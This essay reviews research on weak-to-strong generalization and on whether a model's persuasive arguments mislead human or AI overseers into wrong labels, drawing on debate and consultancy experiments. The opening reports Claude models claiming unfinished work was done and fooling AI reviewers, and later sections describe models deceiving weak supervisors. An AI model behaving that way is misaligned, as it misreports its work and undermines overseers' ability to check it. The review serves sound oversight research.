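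Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes something similar in everyday use, based mostly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down what was missing. Their write-ups sometimes convinced other AI models reviewing the work, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Work in which the model had cheated could look better to a reviewer while achieving less. Redwood Research mainly blames how training rewards models on tasks that are hard to check, and does not think the models have coherent bad goals.

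This is one heavy user's experience with unusually difficult tasks, and the reviewers that were fooled were not people. According to the essay, there is a 70% chance that the specific behavior will be greatly reduced within a year, but similar problems will likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree. Even so, the experience is fairly direct evidence that a model can write misleading text without a plan to mislead.

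Persuasive text can also come from a model other than the student. If people label with the help of an AI assistant, the assistant will probably be a finished product that has already been through feedback training, even if the student hasn't. The assistant doesn't benefit from the student's labels, so its misleading text wouldn't be tailored to the student's advantage, but the overseer's mistakes would still enter the training data.

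A developer could try to refute the premise by auditing the model's explanations on items with known answers. If the model rarely argued for wrong answers, and expressed uncertainty when it did, it would pose little risk of misleading overseers. The audit would have to come after the feedback training, because that training could make the model less candid.

### How often is often enough?

For labels to get worse overall, the model's text must turn more right labels wrong than wrong labels right, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose an overseer would label 70 of 100 items correctly by herself, and a model that is right about 90 of the 100 honestly argues for whatever it believes. If she believed everything it told her, she would label 90 correctly. The model argues for a wrong answer at most 10 times, so her score could fall to 60 only if all 10 of those arguments changed a correct label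 and none of its good arguments corrected any of her 30 mistakes. An overseer who accepted that many bad arguments would presumably accept some good ones too.

So honest mistakes by a much more accurate model are very unlikely to make the labels worse. For that to happen, the text must favor wrong answers considerably more often than the model is itself mistaken, because training rewarded convincing text or because somebody assigned it a side. (One complication is that the strong ceiling measures what a model can do after training on correct labels. Before that training, its answers may be worse, and its arguments with them.)

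The other kind of optimism does not depend on this arithmetic. An overseer's accuracy could rise from 70% to 80% while her remaining errors become the ones her student learns most easily.

The best evidence on this premise comes from experiments in which human judges read arguments for right and wrong answers. The premise would be false if people labeled the same items at least as accurately with the model's text as without it, both before and after the model had trained on the approval of people like them. Kenton and colleagues' frozen judge was a useful supervisor early in training but a bad one later, so a test with an untrained model could miss the problem.

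### Would the student learn the errors?

A student model might not learn the errors its overseer was persuaded to make. A 2025 forum essay, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares the effect to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos, so he learns roughly what the corrected book would have taught him. The essay draws on a theoretical result that student models surpass their teachers when they can't fit the teachers' mistakes without making additional errors. According to the essay, this protection should fail once the student model is strong enough to learn the mistakes too.

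Errors that an overseer was persuaded to make could be easy for a student to learn, because the student, or a model much like it, wrote the persuasive text. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) argues that students correct some of their teachers' errors but tend to learn systematic ones. Its example is sycophancy, where the simple rule "agree with the user" explains a lot of the feedback.

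They tested this on a small scale with a 7-billion-parameter model, which had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. A simulated evaluator gave 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for endorsing one, depending on how "suggestible" the evaluator was. After training, the model still wrongly endorsed the user's answer about 48% of the time, almost exactly as often as before. A model of that size can presumably add single digits, so the feedback failed to bring out something it knew, though it did not create the sycophancy.

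In another version, Harris and colleagues stated in each training prompt how suggestible the evaluator was, then told the model at test time that the evaluator was not suggestible at all. Wrongful endorsements fell to about 22% on average, and accuracy rose from 52% to 74%. The effect depended on luck, since in three of the nine training runs the model never learned to use the description. A student may therefore be able to separate the task from its overseer's weakness if someone describes that weakness accurately, but nobody would know how suggestible a human overseer had been on each item.

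A capable student might also work this out without help, for instance by detecting that its overseer preferred a response because it flattered her. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes a method that could use this knowledge. It trains a model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, and if so, the model learns from its own answer instead of the weak label. This could remove an error caused by persuasion when the student can answer correctly, but not when the student is misled by the same bad argument as the overseer.

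The premise would be false if students trained on persuaded labels did better than students trained on equally accurate labels from a small model.

### Do the experiments really leave persuasion out?

Burns and colleagues' experiments do, and so do most of those that followed. There is a practical reason for it. Researchers want a wide gap between supervisor and student, and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 is too weak to follow an argument. But a few later experiments let the weak model read what the strong one writes:

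- *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used debates as extra context when training the weak model. This improved the results, and debate did better than the alternative oversight techniques it tested. Persuaded errors were possible here, but they evidently did not outweigh the benefit. Combining several weak models also helped, especially when the debates they read were sampled separately, perhaps because an argument that misled one of them was then less likely to reach the others.
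- Wen and colleagues included a method that trains the strong student to write critiques for its weak teacher. It was one of the four methods behind the human researchers' low scores. The student had a direct route to the teacher's judgment, but a low score doesn't reveal whether it misled the teacher or just failed to help.
- In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticizes the strong model's answer and the strong model revises it. Training on this process improved the strong model on reasoning and alignment benchmarks. The weak model doesn't have to decide whether the answer is right, so if the answer persuaded it wrongly, the result would be a poor critique and not a wrong label. The paper expects critiques to help only as long as they are not misleading.

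The premise therefore holds for the standard experiments but not for all weak-to-strong research. Some of the exceptions are encouraging, but all of them used models as supervisors.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that strong students deceive their weak teachers, and do so more as the gap between them grows. This isn't another exception, because the paper measures how students behave after training on the weak labels, and deception at that stage can't have caused errors in those labels. The paper also acknowledges that it can't fully separate deception from the effects of wrong labels.

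Anthropic proposes an experiment with deliberate, exploitable errors. Researchers would add systematic errors to a reward for correct answers and make sure the student understood them, for example by describing them in its prompt. They would then train the student on the flawed reward, with or without a technique such as debate, and evaluate it using the original reward. This could show whether a student exploits weaknesses it knows about. However, it would only cover weaknesses the researchers had thought of, and a model in training may find others.

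### Are human labels otherwise as good?

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if human labels are otherwise no better than a small model's. Suppose a person is 85% accurate alone and 80% accurate after the model has misled her. With a ceiling of 90% and a PGR of 0.5, a student model trained on her labels will reach 85%. An experiment using a small model that is 70% accurate would have predicted 80%, which is too pessimistic even though persuasion made her labels less accurate.

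*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) offers some support for this more hopeful view. Its method involves asking the weak supervisor the same question several times, then removing or giving less weight to labels that seem unreliable. The paper acknowledges that this may not work if the supervisor is consistently wrong, but suggests this is less likely with people, whose annotations are "unlikely to be entirely meaningless or incorrect". It adds that annotators' biases and differences in expertise need further research.

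That expectation is reasonable for people who label on their own, but it is less reassuring for people who have been listening to a persuasive model. Someone who has accepted a bad argument will probably give the same wrong answer each time she is asked, and the method would then count her label as reliable.

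## Why the pattern of labeling errors matters as well as their number

An overseer's consistent mistakes are hard to detect and may also be easier for a student to learn. A student can exceed its teacher only by failing to reproduce some of the teacher's errors, and scattered errors are much harder to reproduce than errors that follow a rule.

### An example with 1,000 labels

Imagine that an overseer labels 1,000 pieces of code as working or faulty and gets 300 of them wrong.

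If the errors fall at random, about 70 of any 100 similar pieces of code have the right label. The student can't predict which labels are wrong, so its best guess is the majority label, which is almost always right in a group of 100. The majority is less reliable when there are fewer similar pieces, and in groups of five it is right only about 84% of the time.

All 300 errors could instead fall on faulty code whose comments argue persuasively that it works, with every other label correct. A student then fits all 1,000 labels if it learns to recognize faulty code except where the comments make this argument, but only 700 if it learns to recognize faulty code without exception. Training therefore favors learning the exception, and the student will again be 70% accurate on new code with the same mix. More labels of the same kind would only reinforce the exception.

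The argument can mislead the student even if the overseer sometimes rejects it. If 400 faulty pieces of code contain it and she accepts it in 300, most of the labels on that code are wrong. A student that follows the majority will get all 400 wrong, 100 more than she did. If 700 faulty pieces contain the argument and she accepts it in 300, most of the labels are right, and the student will correct her 300 errors.

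| Where the 300 errors fall | Overseer | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 70% | close to 100% | close to 1 |
| On all 300 items with a misleading argument | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| On 300 of 400 such items | 70% | 60% | −0.33 |
| On 300 of 700 such items | 70% | close to 100% | close to 1 |

(The table assumes a strong ceiling of 100%, and a student that can tell when the argument is present but not when the overseer will accept it.)

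On these assumptions, a misleading argument harms the student only if it succeeds more than half the time on some kind of item the student can recognize. This is a rough guide, because real students don't take majority votes, and a student that could predict which attempts would succeed could copy those errors even if they were rare.

### What happened when Burns and colleagues changed the errors

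In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested the effect of different kinds of errors. In the first experiment, they ran science questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal representation of each one, which is a long list of numbers. The supervisors were linear classifiers that used only the first part of the list. The student was a classifier of the same type that used the whole list, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the other numbers zero weight. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with correct labels and then labeled another 13,000.

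The students were hardly more accurate than these supervisors, and they agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right. Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the set was exactly as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these labels became far more accurate than the labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so training had removed the noise and kept the supervisor's mistakes. Human labels probably resemble this mixture most, since people make both careless slips and habitual errors.

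The second experiment used the language datasets. For each one, Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels with the same error rate:

- the small model's own labels
- correct labels with random flips
- correct labels with flips on the longest items
- correct labels with flips on the shortest items
- correct labels with flips where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- correct labels with flips where the strong ceiling model was most confident and right

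PGR and the course of training both varied widely among the six. The student often kept improving throughout training with random flips. Its accuracy often rose and then fell with the small model's errors, as it had in reward modeling. It learned the errors much faster when the flips were on the longest items. Any language model can detect length. A stock phrase that reliably persuades reviewers might be equally easy to detect, but a different clever argument for each item would be harder.

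The last experiment was the one that made imitation trivial. Burns and colleagues added a line to every prompt that gave the small model's label as the writer's own opinion and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, from about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. (The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, so the 0.046 hides a lot of variation.)

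No developer would write the overseer's verdict into the prompt, but the experiment shows what to expect from a student that can predict its overseer perfectly. That ability is the worry behind imitation saliency.

### Which errors a student inherits, in theory

Theorists have since worked out when this happens in simplified settings. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

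$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

where the misfit is how far the trained student still disagrees with the labels it learned from. All three quantities are mean squared errors. The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to copy.

In the example of the 1,000 labels, scoring working code as 1 and faulty code as 0 gives the supervisor an error of 0.30. If the errors are random, the student's best answers are 0.7 for working code and 0.3 for faulty code. Its misfit is then 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and its error is 0.3² = 0.09, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. Rounding the student's answers to 0 or 1 makes them all correct. If the errors instead follow the argument and the student learns the exception, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain.

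The proof assumes that the student has unlimited data, can represent the right answer, and chooses from a convex set of functions. The last condition holds when training changes only the final linear layer of a network, but not when it changes the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity condition but adds an error term.

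The theorem measures the gain but doesn't explain why a student would fail to copy an error. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers an explanation, and the earlier comparison with a textbook full of typos rests on it. The paper assumes that most wrongly labeled items have many similar items, or neighbors, that are labeled correctly, and that the student usually treats neighbors alike. Copying a wrong label would then make the student wrong about the neighbors too. Which items count as neighbors depends on the student. In the paper's example, the labels come from a rule that calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly and learn nothing else, while one that starts from a pretrained representation of whole sentences does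 better than the rule.

Errors caused by persuasion could break the assumption about neighbors. If the same argument appears in many items, the closest neighbors of a wrongly labeled item may be other items where that argument misled the overseer.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, reach a similar conclusion for students that learn linearly. Such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. They construct two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also prove that two situations can have the same items and the same weak labels but call for opposite decisions about which supervisor to trust more, and that telling them apart requires some correct labels. In another linear analysis, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can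 reduce its teacher's random error, but the teacher's blind spots limit what the student can learn.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied misleading cues directly. For example, a classifier may tell cows from camels partly by the background, because most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. The student's gain over its teacher shrank as the share of examples that break the usual pattern in the data the teacher labeled moved away from the share in the teacher's training data. If the difference was large enough, the student could fail to beat its teacher even with unlimited labels. Something similar might happen if an overseer learned to trust a kind of argument when it was mostly honest, then labeled items where it was mostly misleading. This is only an analogy, since the teachers in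 the study were image and regression models that read no arguments.

Errors that the supervisor and the student already share are another problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) trained students from 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the tasks that Burns and colleagues used. Students gained more on tasks where their initial mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Differences in accuracy explained part of this, and controlling for them weakened the correlation to −0.35. The weaker figure is the fairer one, but it doesn't establish that similarity causes the smaller gain. The paper also found, across 130 models, that more capable ones make more similar mistakes.

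The pattern of errors matters even if the strong model never misleads anyone on purpose. When it sincerely argues for a wrong answer and the overseer agrees, her label repeats its mistake. Her labels may still be more accurate overall, as the arithmetic of honest mistakes suggested, but training on them won't lead the model to correct the errors that remain, because it would have made those errors anyway.

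### Do persuaded errors follow a pattern that students can learn?

A strong student model can predict which arguments will convince its overseer, so it can predict where she will be wrong. Students copy errors they can predict, so it would probably copy hers. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have trained one student on labels from a persuaded overseer and another on labels that were equally inaccurate for some other reason.

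Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran something like the first half of that experiment. A weaker model read a stronger model's defense of its answers to coding and logic problems, then judged whether they were correct. The defense made the judge more inclined to agree whether or not the answer was right. Adding a critic reduced endorsements of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models. But Elasky and colleagues did not train a student on the resulting labels, so it is unclear how many of the judge's mistaken endorsements a student would have copied.

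The closest formal result concerns eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). A model may have information that someone has tampered with a camera, while the people who train it see only the picture. They want it to report the tampering, but their feedback may reward it for saying what they would believe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent will end up simulating the evaluator instead of answering honestly. Intuitively, an honest answer earns less reward wherever the evaluator is predictably wrong.

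The theorem covers persuaded errors if they are learnable, but whether they are is the point in dispute. It also describes an ideal agent that earns the highest possible reward however its circumstances change. The students that Burns and colleagues trained were far from this ideal and often failed to fit their supervisors' errors. The theorem is better read as a limit that students may approach as they become more capable.

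Evidence on whether models can predict their judges is mixed. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a small model learned to convince a GPT-4-level judge well enough to beat its own earlier version in 82.5% of debates. But a model can learn to write convincing text without being able to predict what will convince. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested this kind of prediction on a model whose plans a simulator had scored during training. The model was given 441 pairs of plans, each pair for the same task, and could not reliably tell which plan had scored and which had not. However, the simulator was software, not a person, and a student doesn't need to make such forecasts explicitly, since it only needs some feature of the item that correlates with the overseer's mistakes.

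People's mistakes may be hard to predict without examples. In *ChatBench* (2025), GPT-4o simulated people answering questions with an AI's help. At first it failed to reproduce their mistakes and greatly overstated their success. After fine-tuning on real conversations, it matched their results more closely. A student in weak-to-strong training gets similar examples, because the labels it learns from contain the overseer's mistakes.

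Existing data on human preferences comes closer to a real test. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers shifts in judgment that depend on a rater's state during the work, much like the changes in trust and standards described earlier. It argues that reward models will learn these shifts because the shifts push ratings in a consistent direction, whereas neural networks tolerate a good deal of random error. In its example, a bias raises the probability that raters prefer one of two equally good responses from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits this exactly will score the favored response about 0.12 higher. The difference is small, but training an assistant to earn the highest score rewards it for producing the favored feature every time.

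Something like this has happened with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that people slightly prefer longer responses and that RLHF greatly amplifies this preference. It also cites evidence that agreement with a user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which response people prefer. However, some of the bias in reward models doesn't come from the people they imitate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI evaluators for features such as flattery, length and vagueness, and found that their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. These studies make it plausible that students learn a consistent human bias and even exaggerate it. They don't show that this also happens when a specific argument has persuaded someone to give up a right answer.

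Some persuaded errors may also be scattered. If one reviewer falls for appeals to documentation, another falls for confident prose, and a third is persuaded only when she is tired, their mistakes may partly cancel when a student learns from all of them. The student may also be trained on only the item and the label, without the argument that persuaded the reviewer. It could then copy the error only if it could predict the argument from the item. That should be easier when the student, or a similar model, wrote the argument.

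### Could the student learn to discount the labels?

A student that can recognize manipulation could ignore the labels that resulted from it. But plain training rewards the student for predicting those labels, and recognizing manipulation helps it do so. Training therefore needs something else that favors the correct answer.

The confidence loss gives some weight to the student's own predictions. Liu and colleagues' remedy for misleading cues also relies on those predictions, training the student a second time on only the items where it is most confident. This improved results consistently across ten pairs of image models. But both methods depend on the student being right when it is confident. If it has already learned to follow a misleading argument, retraining on its confident answers could reinforce the mistake.

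Another option is to filter the labels before the student sees them. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether its answer was correct. They trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, then used it to select the most trustworthy labels on five other sets. The table shows the results for one student with 13 billion parameters, whose teacher was 43.1% accurate.

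| What the student learned from | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 73.8% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7% |
| Weak labels the teacher was most confident about | 75.1% |
| Weak labels on which two teachers agreed | 76.7% |
| Weak labels that the trust function selected | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

Filtering almost closed the gap, but only when the filter had learned from correct answers. Choosing the labels that the teacher was confident about barely helped, which is discouraging for human oversight because someone who has accepted a bad argument may be very confident. Developers also can't read a person's activations, so they would have to predict her mistakes from the item, the argument and her behavior. The trust function also became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it to a different type of task, such as from multiple-choice questions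 to chess.

Burns and colleagues also report a result that gives more reason for hope. They trained simple classifiers on correct labels to read answers from a strong model's internal representation, and these were 72% accurate on average. Accuracy rose to 78% when they first fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels. These classifiers were also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned model's own answers. So a student model that repeats its supervisor's wrong answers may still represent the right ones in a form that a developer can extract.

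This method needs correct labels too. Li and Cai find that the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how much uncertainty the other data leaves, not on the size of the student's representation, so a modest number might be enough. Those labels would have to include items with persuasive arguments. In the example of 1,000 labels, a check that covered only code without the argument would find no errors.

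### Weak-to-strong deception is a different problem

*Super(ficial)-alignment* uses the term "weak-to-strong deception" to describe a student that behaves well on matters its supervisor understands and badly on matters the supervisor doesn't. The experiments don't involve persuading anyone, although the term suggests persuasion.

In the first set of experiments, a weak model taught a strong one to recognize which of two responses was less harmful. The researchers then repeated the training with a conflicting goal. In one version they rewarded the strong model directly for harmful choices, and in another they also trained it on examples of helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness. They calculated a deception score from the items that the strong model got right without the conflict and wrong with it. The score is the share of these items on which the strong model knew the answer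 and the weak one did not. A model counted as knowing the answer if a version of it trained on correct labels was more than 75% confident.

The researchers expected the student to lose its low-confidence answers first and the answers that only it could get right last. In almost every experiment, however, it lost some that only it could get right. Putting an intermediate model between supervisor and student lowered the deception score somewhat. Deception rises as the gap between the models grows, but part of this rise may occur because a stronger student can correctly answer more questions that its supervisor can't. More of its losses would fall on those questions even if they were spread evenly over everything it could answer.

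*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) measures a similar failure, which it calls blind-spot deception, by counting cases where the strong model is confidently wrong and the weak model is uncertain. It found that blind-spot deception was most closely associated with variance in the strong model.

Weak-to-strong deception and persuasion also affect different items. The deception occurs where the supervisor doesn't know the answer, so a better-informed supervisor would help. Persuaded errors are on items the overseer would have labeled correctly on her own. To count them, researchers need to know how people label the same items with and without the model's argument.

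## Experiments in which human judges were argued into wrong answers

The main experiments on human judges show that people often answer wrongly after listening to someone defend a wrong answer, but how often the argument caused the error is much harder to establish. In some experiments, the judges also read an argument for the right answer. In others, they knew nothing about the question beforehand, so nobody could argue them out of a right answer they already held.

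### Judges who could look at the story

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) came closest to comparing how judges did with and without arguments. The questions were about stories of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and each had two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. The 194 judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds with the story, enough to search it but not to read it.

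The judges rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with short quotations supporting each option, and the story with both the quotations and a written argument for each option. Fourteen freelance writers who had the full story wrote the arguments. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the option they had defended, and the bonus was five times larger if that option was wrong.

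Accuracy varied with how the researchers had picked the wrong option:

| Whom the wrong option had tempted in earlier tests | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried readers and people who read the whole story | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| People who read the whole story only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

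The quotations helped, but adding the arguments reduced that gain by 1.6 to 4.6 points in every row. Parrish and colleagues interpret this as showing that the arguments had no clear effect.

The judges did respond to features of the arguments that had little to do with the truth, such as length. For every ten extra words in an argument, they were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right answers were not significantly longer than arguments for wrong ones. Of the 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after finding them too misleading. This would have protected them from bad arguments but also kept them from using good ones.

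In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the team then tested whether rebuttals would help. They hired 32 freelancers as judges, kept the better half, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment, with the option to abstain. Without arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%. With the opening arguments they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%, and with the rebuttals added they were right 72.2% and wrong 20.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant, and they nearly vanished when the team changed the bonuses so that it paid to abstain unless at least 75% sure. Judges were then wrong slightly more than 13% of the time with or without arguments.

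So reading a pair of opposing arguments may have lowered these judges' accuracy by two or three points, or not at all. Neither experiment shows the effect of an argument for the wrong answer on its own, because the judges always saw it with an argument for the right one. The judges could also search the story themselves, which makes these fairly mild tests of persuasion. An overseer of a very capable model may have no source to check.

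### Judges who could not look at the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used similar questions but hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants all worked for New York University. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team, six were on the research team, and one was a master's student. They took turns as judges and as experts who had read the story. Experts could write whatever they liked, but the software marked verbatim quotations so that the judge knew they were real.

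Some sessions were debates and others were consultancies, in which the expert was randomly assigned an answer to defend and so defended the wrong one about half the time. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered her score. Of the 413 sessions, 154 debates and 96 consultancies used human experts, while 87 debates and 76 consultancies used GPT-4 in their place.

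| Judge's accuracy | Human experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultancy overall | 74% | 80% |
| Consultancy, expert defends the right answer | about 88% | 74% |
| Consultancy, expert defends the wrong answer | 60% | 87% |

(The 88% is an estimate that assumes human consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often.)

With human experts, the difference between debate and consultancy was barely significant (p = 0.04). The most important result for persuasion is that human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

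Judges who heard only from a consultant trying to fool them were wrong 40% of the time, but they would have been wrong about half the time if they had decided before hearing from him. They had not read the stories, and in 91% of debates their opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. Having real quotations and being able to question the consultant apparently helped the judges more than his arguments misled them.

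It is therefore unclear how many of the mistakes were persuaded errors. If 100 judges had simply guessed, about 50 would have been right. Suppose that after a dishonest consultancy, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The consultant may have talked nobody out of a right guess, while ten judges who would have guessed wrong saw through him. Or all 50 who would have guessed wrong may have seen through him, while 40 who would have guessed right believed him. The number of persuaded errors could be anything from 0 to 40, and even those judges would have given up a random guess rather than a belief they held.

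The same 40% would mean something different for an overseer with knowledge of her own. If she could label 80% of items correctly unaided, and a dishonest expert misled her as often as he misled these judges, her accuracy would fall by 20 points. She might be harder to mislead because she would know more, but an experiment in which the judges start out knowing nothing can't show whether she would be.

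### Missing evidence did more damage than eloquence

Michael and colleagues examined every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong judgment and tagged the causes. A session could have several tags. The accuracy figures imply only about 25 wrong judgments in debate and 25 in consultancy, so the percentages are rough.

In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 24%, the consultant had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. Rhetoric and style swayed the judge in only 8% (about two sessions). In the debates that ended in a wrong answer, the most common problem was that the honest debater didn't use the evidence well (46%). The judge missed a clear argument in 38% of these debates and stopped after a single round in 25%.

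One pair of transcripts shows how a consultant can mislead a judge by leaving out evidence. The judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a story, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. The consultant had to defend the answer that Pashkov wanted trouble for the Americans, and repeatedly cited a real quotation in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge was suspicious and asked what a dishonest person would cite for the other answer. The consultant mentioned that the police later arrested the Cubans, but called it a tough sell. He never mentioned that Pashkov had planted the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. After many rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that the consultant might be hiding evidence. In a debate on the same question, the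 opposing expert quoted the passage about the invoice, and the judge finished 99% sure of the right answer.

The researchers picked these transcripts because they were interesting, so they aren't typical. But they illustrate the selective quotation described earlier and show that a judge can suspect that something was left out without being able to recover it. Michael and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with experts who are better at obscuring evidence, or with questions that require more evidence.

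### GPT-4 was a poor liar, but newer models may not be

GPT-4 deceived judges only 13% of the time when it defended a wrong answer. Judges were less accurate when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell from GPT-4's clumsy lies that it was defending a wrong answer, but still had some doubts when it was honest. It often repeated quotations, and judges learned that asking for a summary of the whole story could expose the answer it was supposed to argue against. The team thought that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest might partly explain why it deceived so poorly, and acknowledged that a better prompt might have made it more convincing.

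The 13% is now of mainly historical interest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Their 507 human judges, spread over five versions of the experiment, considered claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges in each version started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In the consultancy version, accuracy was 51.25% before the session and 48.75% afterward, which is no significant change. (Debate did better than consultancy here, as it also did for claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025).)

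GPT-4's judges also started near 50%, and they finished at 80%. A more persuasive model does not account for the whole difference, because these judges could ask for verified quotations from a story that contained the answer. An average can also stay flat when the consultant corrects some people and misleads about as many others.

A judge that knows more to begin with can end up less accurate than it started. Carro and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, as a judge. Without any planted beliefs, it was 84.4% accurate before consultancy and 76.6% accurate afterward. The drop was significant, even though this labeler's parameters never changed.

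In all of these consultancies, the experimenters made the expert defend wrong answers half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead let people question an early OpenAI chat model that wasn't set up to mislead them. Each of 192 participants answered four difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The model's own answer was wrong on exactly one of each participant's four questions.

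Participants were 55% accurate before talking to the model and 71% afterward, still below the model's 75%. When the model was wrong, though, they answered correctly in only 72 of 192 cases (38%). They would probably have done better alone, although they may have found those questions harder than the rest. Overall, the labels became more accurate, but a larger share of the remaining errors matched the model's, as the earlier arithmetic of honest mistakes predicts.

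People's odds on the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Half of them also read arguments for both answers before the conversation, which made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

### Rhetoric that an opponent could answer

Omission is harder in a debate, because the opponent can supply whatever is missing. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric still sways judges in a debate. Each of the 369 participants read one debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. Language models had written both sides, one accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had found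 especially suspicious.

There were four stories and 68 debates. Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side's later speeches used a rhetorical technique:

- Anchoring, in which the speaker keeps returning to a frame set by the opening facts.
- Logical fallacies, such as presenting two options as the only ones.
- Jargon that sounds technical or legal but adds nothing.
- Verbosity, which included an extra supporting reason as well as more words.

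Half of these versions gave the technique to the side that accused the culprit, and half gave it to the other side. On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was significant by itself, which isn't surprising with about 75 people per technique. The study supports an effect when the four techniques are pooled, but it can't show which of them matter.

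The 8.6 points are not a change from the plain debates. They are half the difference between the two placements of the technique, as the raw figures show (side A always spoke first):

| Who used a technique | Participants | Chose side A |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% |
| Side A | 148 | 66.9% |
| Side B | 149 | 49.7% |

The techniques raised side B's share from 29% in the plain debates to 50%, but did not raise side A's. This asymmetry is uncertain because only 72 people read the plain debates, and their figure could be off by ten points in either direction.

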